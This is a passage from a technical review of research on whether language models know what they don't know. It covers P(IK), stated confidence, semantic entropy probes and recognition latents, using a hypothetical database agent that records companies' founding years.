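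P(IK) passes the first part of this test. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 per cent. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78 per cent, although the training for P(IK) had used only questions without accompanying text. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

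Misleading material is a harder test. The researchers added worked solutions to school maths problems as hints. Hints that led to a wrong answer gave a lower P(IK) than correct hints, but still partly fooled the model. Hints meant for a different problem lowered P(IK).

Agents that run their own searches are worse at judging whether they know the answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to state its confidence with and without tools. On general-knowledge questions that it got wrong in every set-up, its average confidence was 0.879 without search, 0.901 with search, and 0.948 after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on search tasks. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on competition maths, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.968 to 0.868 after similar training. Xuan and colleagues suggest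 that noisy search results inflate certainty, whereas running code gives definite feedback. If this holds for the database agent, a failed search could make it more confident in its original guess.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, found a related problem in larger models, in experiments updated in August 2026. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy on 783 factual questions from 75.5 to 90.7 per cent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.08 to 0.21. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Kale attributes the increases to overconfidence, but this can't fully explain GPT-5's result. A model that is right 90.7 per cent of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 9.3 points on average, so an ECE of 0.17 must include some underconfidence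 or come from a different set of questions.

The effect of search may also depend on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, search helped with macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science. The study cites earlier work in which search improved calibration.

### Stated confidence in current models

Users of commercial models often can't read token probabilities, so they ask the model for a number instead, such as "90 per cent sure", which researchers call verbalised confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that later studies have replicated the 2022 findings, but that results vary by task and model and that stated numbers do not measure the same thing as token probabilities. Training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities.

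On easy questions, a model's stated confidence can rank correct answers above wrong ones very well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash on trivia. These figures are imprecise because each model answered 99 questions and got only eight or nine wrong. When they kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the stated confidence crossed 0.8 for 4 to 9 per cent of answers. If an agent searched whenever its confidence was below 0.8, the rewording alone would change whether it searched in those cases.

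Small models are far less consistent. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing. Rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed on 26.8 per cent of those questions when wrong answers carried a penalty. The verbal labels, once converted to probabilities, had a low ECE mainly because the values stayed close to the average success rate, and they separated right from wrong answers poorly.

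Hidden states often contain a better-calibrated signal than the model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on trivia questions. The probe read the hidden state after the model had reasoned but before it answered. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, the ECE was 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. Other probes beat stated confidence using only the question.

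A probe's advantage over stated confidence is sometimes in calibration rather than ranking. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct only 70 per cent of the time.

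An agent can't use a probe's score unless it receives it, so Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the score itself. They took samples of the original model's reasoning and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. In one sample, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), and the replacement lowered the stated confidence from 85 to 66 per cent, which is still high for a wrong answer. Training on such samples cut the ECE on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. The resulting model can run the test without outside help.

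### Whether current models admit ignorance

An agent can also show that it recognises its ignorance by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the first version launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, even though v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

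The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. A model that refused every question would score 0 per cent, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't bring an equal tendency to abstain when the model lacks the answer.

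### Can self-evaluation ground the requirement?

P(True) and P(IK) fit different parts of the requirement. P(True) for 1987 tests whether the agent knows that the founding year is 1987, as the write rule requires. P(IK) tests whether the agent knows the founding year at all, which is what the search and recognition rules depend on. A low P(True) for one proposed answer is not enough for recognised ignorance, because a model can reject James Monroe as the third president and still know that it was Jefferson.

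Self-evaluation has a clear advantage over a probe that only a developer reads. Algorithmic knowledge requires the agent to have the test in its own local state, and a model that writes "I am not sure of the year" can use those words when it chooses its next action. The numerical scores, P(True) and P(IK), affect the agent's actions only if the software around the model puts them into the prompt or uses them directly to decide whether to search.

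A model's written verdict on whether it knows an answer may not reflect its knowledge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average.

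The gap could arise even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention very well if a model simply abstains whenever its confidence is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, where the probability of the final answer captures less of the uncertainty.

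Models may also copy how people talk about confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) estimates which training texts most influenced a model's stated confidence. It compares texts that share words with the question and answer against texts that share words with the request for confidence. For OLMo2-13B, the question-and-answer texts had more influence in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the confidence texts did. The ratio was 1.42 for the smaller OLMo2-7B, so this kind of copying is not universal. The evidence is also suggestive at best, because the method relies on shared words and approximate influence scores.

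In a log, an agent that writes "I am not sure" before every search looks compliant with the recognition rule, but the same reluctance to commit could produce both the words and the search, whether or not the agent knows the year. A developer can test this by comparing the agent's verdicts on whether it knows with its success rate over repeated attempts without search. The developer has to keep the wording of the question fixed and check the verdicts separately after searches.

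A model may reliably judge whether it knows an answer and still act wrongly on that judgement. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B received instructions with different confidence thresholds for answering. When its confidence was 80 per cent and the threshold was about 53.5 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instructions called for an answer. A developer who wants the database agent to search whenever a score falls below a particular value should have ordinary code compare the two.

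## Probes for semantic entropy

An agent that knows a founding year will keep giving the same one when asked again, while an agent that is guessing will often change its answer. Semantic entropy quantifies this difference by measuring how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

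### From sampled answers to a number

The model first answers the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, so "1987" and "It was founded in 1987" go together, while "1985" gets its own group. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

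SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The simplest estimate of p(c) is the fraction of the samples in that group.

Suppose the database agent answers 1987 six times, 1985 three times and 1991 once. The semantic entropy of these answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would give 0. The highest possible value for ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30, which occurs when all ten years are different.

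None of these steps uses the correct answer. Even so, across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness.

The grouping step sometimes separates answers that give the same date at different levels of detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but is not entailed by it, so the method formed two groups and scored a correct model as uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with nested answers such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". A developer can avoid it for founding years by asking for only a four-digit year.

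Ten samples can also be too few to reveal a model's uncertainty. If a model answers 1987 with probability 0.9 and some other year with probability 0.1, it will give ten identical answers about 35 per cent of the time, and its measured entropy will then be zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the usual sample sizes underestimate semantic entropy.

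*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples. The method keeps a probability distribution over the true share of the model's answers that has each meaning, and draws more samples only while the resulting entropy estimate is too imprecise. It also uses the probability that the model assigned to each sampled answer. If the first sample is "1987" and the model gave that text a probability of 0.95, no other year can have more than 0.05, so one sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. On average, the method needed 59 per cent as many samples to detect errors equally well.

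### Reading the entropy from one hidden state

A semantic entropy probe avoids the repeated sampling. All ten samples start from the same prompt, and the model's computation on that prompt fixes how likely each answer is. The hidden states should therefore contain information about the spread of answers before the model writes anything. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether a linear probe can extract this information in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

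The researchers built their training data from questions alone. For each question, the model gave its most likely answer, and they stored its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". They chose the cut-off that minimises the total squared distance of the scores from their group's mean. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the cut-off falls between 0.3 and 1.6. "High" is therefore relative to the other training questions rather than to a fixed level of uncertainty.

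The researchers then fitted a linear probe to these labels, so the sampling happens only during training. After that, the probe needs one pass of the model over the text, while estimating entropy by sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the answer and at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. Only the prompt position can help the database agent decide whether to search. They tried every layer, and for the main comparisons they joined the hidden states from five neighbouring layers. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the entropy probe worked best on the last five, while a probe for correctness worked best on layers 18 to 22.

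The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (real Google searches). Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini generated short answers, while Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B generated full sentences. In later layers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of short answers, and slightly lower before the answer. These figures measure how well the probes predict the spread of the answers, not how well they predict errors.

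Some of the highest figures are less impressive than they look because they come from BioASQ, which contains many yes-no questions. These allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues think the probe for Llama-2-7B scored so well on BioASQ largely by recognising yes-no questions.

An experiment with added text gives better evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although its training data had no such passages. Like P(IK), the score therefore responds to useful text in the prompt. But a registry page with the wrong year would presumably make the agent's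 answers just as consistent, and the score would then fall even though the answer was wrong.

### Training on entropy or on correctness

The obvious alternative to a semantic entropy probe is a probe trained on correctness labels. Kossen and colleagues tested both kinds on the same datasets they had used for training, and neither had a clear advantage at predicting errors. The average difference ranged from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of entropy probes to 2.0 points in favour of correctness probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. For Llama-2-7B, correctness probes did better on three of the four datasets.

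Entropy probes predicted errors better on unfamiliar tasks. In the main comparison, the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Entropy probes had the higher average AUROC for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still predicted errors better than either kind of probe.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, while a correctness label also depends on the outside world and on a sometimes unreliable answer key. In support, they found that probes predicted entropy from hidden states considerably better than they predicted correctness.

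The other explanation is that a correctness probe may learn shortcuts that work for only one dataset. Suppose an agent usually gets the founding years of banks right and those of restaurants wrong. A probe trained on these companies could score well just by distinguishing banks from restaurants, which wouldn't help with questions about chemistry. This explanation is plausible, but the yes-no questions in BioASQ suggest that entropy probes learn shortcuts too.

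Entropy labels have a practical advantage that doesn't depend on either explanation. A developer can create them without knowing the right answers, and so can train the probe on the agent's real workload, including questions about small family firms whose founding years appear in no answer key. The probe then doesn't have to generalize as far beyond its training data. The developer still needs some correct answers to measure how often the probe fails to flag a year the agent doesn't know.

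### Replications on newer models

Two studies by overlapping teams at Oxford have since tested both kinds of probe on newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, applying the probes before the model answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) covers four models, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers seven. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

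| Questions | Models | Sampled entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Medical exams (MedicalQA) | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Mixed exams (MMLU) | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The correctness probe beats the entropy probe in four of the five rows and ties in the other. The four-model study had only 150 test questions per dataset, so its smaller gaps are weak evidence, but the pattern favours correctness labels more than the 2024 results did. These are all familiar tasks, though, so the figures don't test the main claim for entropy probes, which is that they transfer better.

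The seven-model study also trained a small network to predict the whole distribution of answer meanings from the prompt's hidden state, instead of a single "high" or "low". The spread of this distribution predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.708 on trivia and 0.623 on MMLU, slightly worse than an entropy probe. Testing a network on the dataset it had not trained on lowered its AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05. The network can also rate a particular answer, as P(True) does. It easily recognised answers that belonged to a different question, but its AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones was only about 0.52 to 0.62.

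### Wrong answers that never vary

If agent B guesses 1987 every time, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as agent A's, even if the company started in 1991. A correctness label would mark B's answer as wrong during training, but an entropy label would be the same for both agents. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases because their method targets arbitrary errors, not errors that a model repeats after learning them from bad data.

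These steady errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions included a large cluster with an entropy of about zero, some right and some wrong. A correctness probe gave the answers in this cluster different scores, and its AUROC for the model was 0.888, against 0.844 for sampled entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813 for the probe.

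Semantic entropy is much worse at detecting common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, a small gap that gave an AUROC of 0.58. Probes on hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. Sampling settings also matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found more confident errors at lower temperatures, which make sampling less random.

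Errors that a model makes consistently matter most when the permitted error rate is low. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues chose thresholds that should have kept the error rate among answered questions below a target. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods missed the strict targets by a wide margin, because the answers with the lowest entropy still included too many errors. Adding a correctness probe brought the error rate closer to the target. On trivia, however, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 for Qwen but lowered it from 0.884 to 0.863 for Llama.

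### Questions with several good answers

High entropy can mislead too. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain when it indicates ignorance. Let p* be the true distribution of answers to a question and p the model's distribution. The model's expected surprise at the true answers then has two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true answers, which no amount of knowledge can remove. Tomov and colleagues measure ignorance by the second part, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one.

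A founding year normally has one right answer, so H(p*) is zero and the model's ignorance is −ln p(correct year). High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If an agent's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives the right year a probability of at most 0.6, whichever year that is. Low entropy doesn't rule out ignorance, and makes it unlikely only if the model performs well on average, so that confident errors are rare.

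Even the first guarantee fails when a question has several good answers. In one example, the question is to name an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Tomov and colleagues estimate the answers' true shares from how often each appears with the topic in a large body of text, which gives 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that matches these shares exactly knows everything there is to know about the question, but its entropy is about 1.1 nats, higher than that of the agent that wavers between three founding years.

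No formula computed from p alone can fix this, because the same p is compatible with both knowledge and ignorance. If the true distribution equals p, the model's ignorance is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely among K options, its ignorance is at least ln K. A probe reads a hidden state, which might contain more information than p, but entropy labels don't train the probe to distinguish the two cases.

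Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one too vague to answer. Their score is 1 if a method rejects the wrong answers first and 0 if it rejects answers at random. Averaged over five models, sampled semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. All 16 methods they tested got worse, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262 on questions with several answers.

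An agent that lacks the fact should search, one with several good answers can give any of them, and one with a vague question should ask what the user means. The question about the company formed by a merger is vague. An agent that knows both dates and alternates between 1987 and 1994 has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and searching for the year again won't help if the task doesn't specify which legal entity it concerns. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tries to detect such questions by comparing possible readings of the question instead of sampled answers, but its average AUROC is only about 0.63.

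### What the score can ground

A semantic entropy probe is best suited to the search rule, which requires an agent that doesn't know the year to search before writing. The score is available before the agent answers, it applies to the question as a whole, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary search.

For the write rule, high entropy can show a violation even when the developer doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the agent writes years at the same temperature the developer used for sampling, and gives three different years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At most one of them is right, so the agent will write a wrong year in at least 40 per cent of runs. This argument does not apply to an agent that always writes its most likely answer, since that answer may be right.

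Low entropy cannot show that the agent obeys the write rule. Suppose the agent does not know the founding years of 100 out of 2,000 companies, and for 40 of those 100 it guesses the same wrong year every time. Even a perfect entropy probe would flag only the other 60. If it raised no false alarms, 40 of the 1,940 unflagged years would be wrong, or about 2.1 per cent, which is too many for a 99 per cent requirement. Training the probe better would not help, because the entropy of those 40 answers is zero.

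The recognition rule requires the agent itself to have the probe's result. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models know what they don't know but "just don't know they know". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) similarly attributes overconfident errors to a mismatch between how much a model's answers vary and how much uncertainty it expresses. Even if the agent received the probe's flag, it would mean only "my answers to this question vary", which is weaker than "I do not know the year".

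Entropy can count against an agent that obeys the recognition rule. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model has low entropy if it consistently replies "I don't know", just as it does if it consistently gives the right answer. An agent that admits its ignorance in all ten samples would have zero entropy, so a developer has to count refusals separately before computing the entropy of the remaining answers.

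## Internal features for known and unknown entities

A semantic entropy probe uses the direction in a model's hidden states that best predicts a label chosen by a researcher. Another approach first splits the hidden states into simpler parts, called features, then checks whether any of them track what the model knows. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some features that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. By changing these features, they could make a model refuse a question or invent an answer, so the features may influence whether the model answers as well as predict its errors.

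### Splitting a hidden state into latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a latent, and each a is a number showing how strongly x contains it. The term b is the same for every x. There are more directions than x has numbers, but for any one x nearly all the strengths are zero. Training favours a sum close to x and penalises nonzero strengths. The autoencoders in this study also set any strength below a learned threshold to zero, so each latent is either active or inactive at a given token.

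This training uses no labels. Researchers find out what a latent responds to by looking at the text that activates it, and many latents have a recognisable topic. Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

### The search for recognition latents

The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had each model complete sentences about their attributes, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They acknowledge that these labels are rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but not the attributes tested.

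They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and recorded how often each latent was active. For unknown entities, a latent's separation score is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. A latent that is active on 70 per cent of unknown films and 5 per cent of known ones scores 0.65. To find latents that work for every kind of entity, the team ranked them by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. The best latents were in the middle layers.

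In Gemma 2 2B, the top-scoring known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tried the latents on sentences about companies such as Sony and Walmart, which the search didn't include, and consider the latents highly general.

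These features are still quite unreliable on new names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity latent was active for 53 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama. Some of the titles may match older text. Even so, an agent running on either Gemma model would have skipped the search for nearly half of the songs if it searched only when this latent was active.

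### Steering the model into refusal or invention

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state, x + αd, while the model processes a question. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and steered at the last token of each entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction.

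Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it refuse almost all of them, and steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply.

In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player when the unknown-entity latent was turned up. In another, it normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the known-entity latent was turned up. The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

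Steering also changed how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them retrieve an entity's attributes. For example, one head in Gemma 2 2B extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, though, the top unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons.

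The researchers found the latents in the base model, which only predicts text, yet the same latents steer refusals in the chat model. Later training therefore seems to have linked refusal to an existing recognition signal.

### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the two fit together in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced part of the network with 30 million features, which play much the same role as latents, and traced which of them led to a given answer.

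When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises that it can't find a sports figure of that name. This response comes from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

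This pathway can misfire. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and this prevented a refusal. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude refuse. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the known-answer features were inactive, and Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

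In terms of algorithmic knowledge, the pathway treats every output except "Yes" as ignorance, but a familiar name alone can produce a "Yes".

Lindsey and colleagues warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to push features far beyond their original strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

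### How a small model computes recognition

An autoencoder can show that a recognition signal exists but not how the model computes it. *Localising recognition*, an online post about the small model GPT-2, traces the computation without an autoencoder. It starts with ten two-word phrases, five familiar ("George Bush", "Social Security") and five unfamiliar ("Shark car", "Time swing"), and finds a first-layer neuron that is active on the familiar ones.

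The neuron depends on three checks:

1. The current token often ends a familiar pair.
2. It matches the token before it. If so, one attention head attends almost entirely to that earlier token, and otherwise it spreads its attention over about five tokens.
3. The earlier token often begins a familiar pair.

Applying these checks to GPT-2's whole vocabulary produces a list of pairs that the model should recognise. It contains "Tom Brady" and "United Airlines", but also "Samsung Davis" and "Pope Anna". The post predicts such mistakes, because the attention head can only approximately store which tokens belong together.

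None of the three checks involves a fact about United Airlines. The neuron would respond the same way whether or not GPT-2 had learned when the airline started. The latents in larger models are in later layers and may use more information, but the example shows that a model can recognise a name with very little.

### Whether models rely on these signals

The original experiments used a very strong steering vector, roughly twice as long as the hidden state vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked what happens at strengths that occur naturally. They first confirmed that the two latents in Gemma 2 2B separate known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. They then changed the unknown-entity latent in several ways and tested each change on 400 questions about unknown entities. The table shows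 how often the model abstained, meaning it gave no real answer.

| Change to the unknown-entity latent | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | 33% | 79% |
| The value that steering reaches, at the name only | 37% | 49% |
| A high but natural value, at the name only | 37% | 38.5% |

The last increase is too small to distinguish from chance. In another test, Che and Li matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones, and the model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent's natural value into the matching known-entity question reproduced only 12 per cent of this difference, and copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5 per cent. Neither result was clearly above zero. The original steering therefore shows that these latents can control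 refusal, but not that the model normally relies on them.

However, the hidden state at the entity's name does affect accuracy. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity latent recovered none.

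A familiarity direction did better than the latents. Che and Li computed it as the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying natural values along this direction from unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89 per cent of the difference in abstention. Copying values the other way removed only 7 per cent of it, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma the figures were 27 and 61 per cent. So familiarity can affect refusal at natural strengths, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on whether the researcher replaces the values for known or unknown entities.

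Newer models can also respond strongly to steering. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a similar direction in one layer. Refusals rose from 24 to 100 per cent on well-known Polish entities and fell from 73 per cent to zero on unknown ones. But this was the only one of the study's twelve models that refused without steering. The other eleven also had a readable familiarity signal, but it did not lead them to abstain.

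Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap within a single model. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the invented ones. Amplifying a latent for unrecognised names by up to fifty times did not change the model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues steered a different latent in an earlier layer, so the two results are compatible.

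Even when steering produces refusals, the signal may not represent ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals of harmful requests. The two share a general commitment to refuse and separate sharply only in the final layers. Strong steering in an earlier layer might act on that shared commitment.

### A famous company with a missing year

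Suppose the database agent has to record the founding year of a famous airline but has never learned it. The airline's name activates the known-entity signal, which suppresses the default refusal, so the agent writes a plausible year, much as Claude named a plausible paper for Karpathy.

A linear probe can separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly even in a model that can't reliably say who the famous people are. Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and the probe achieved an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all of them. Brzezinka then asked each model five times to say in one sentence who each of 42 famous athletes was. Under strict marking, the smallest model got none of the athletes right all five times, and the largest got 19. Under more lenient marking, they got 6 and 33. The models refused to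 answer only twice in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

Models also claim to recognise made-up names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14 to 20 per cent of them. A model might therefore treat a small firm with an ordinary-sounding name as familiar.

The write rule can fall far short of its requirement even if the recognition test never errs. Suppose the agent recognises 1,500 of 2,000 companies and knows the founding years of 1,200 of them, but of none of the 500 it doesn't recognise. The test flags those 500 and misses the 300 companies that the agent recognises but whose founding years it doesn't know. The agent therefore doesn't know one in five of the unflagged years, while a 99 per cent requirement allows one in a hundred.

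For a famous company, the year may also be stored in the network but hard to retrieve. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in its tests, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Reasoning reduced the failures to 11–12 per cent. Under the ideal operator K, an agent can count as knowing such a year, because its local state includes whatever training left in the network, whereas under X it knows the year only if its own procedure can retrieve it. Letting the agent reason for longer might then make a search unnecessary.

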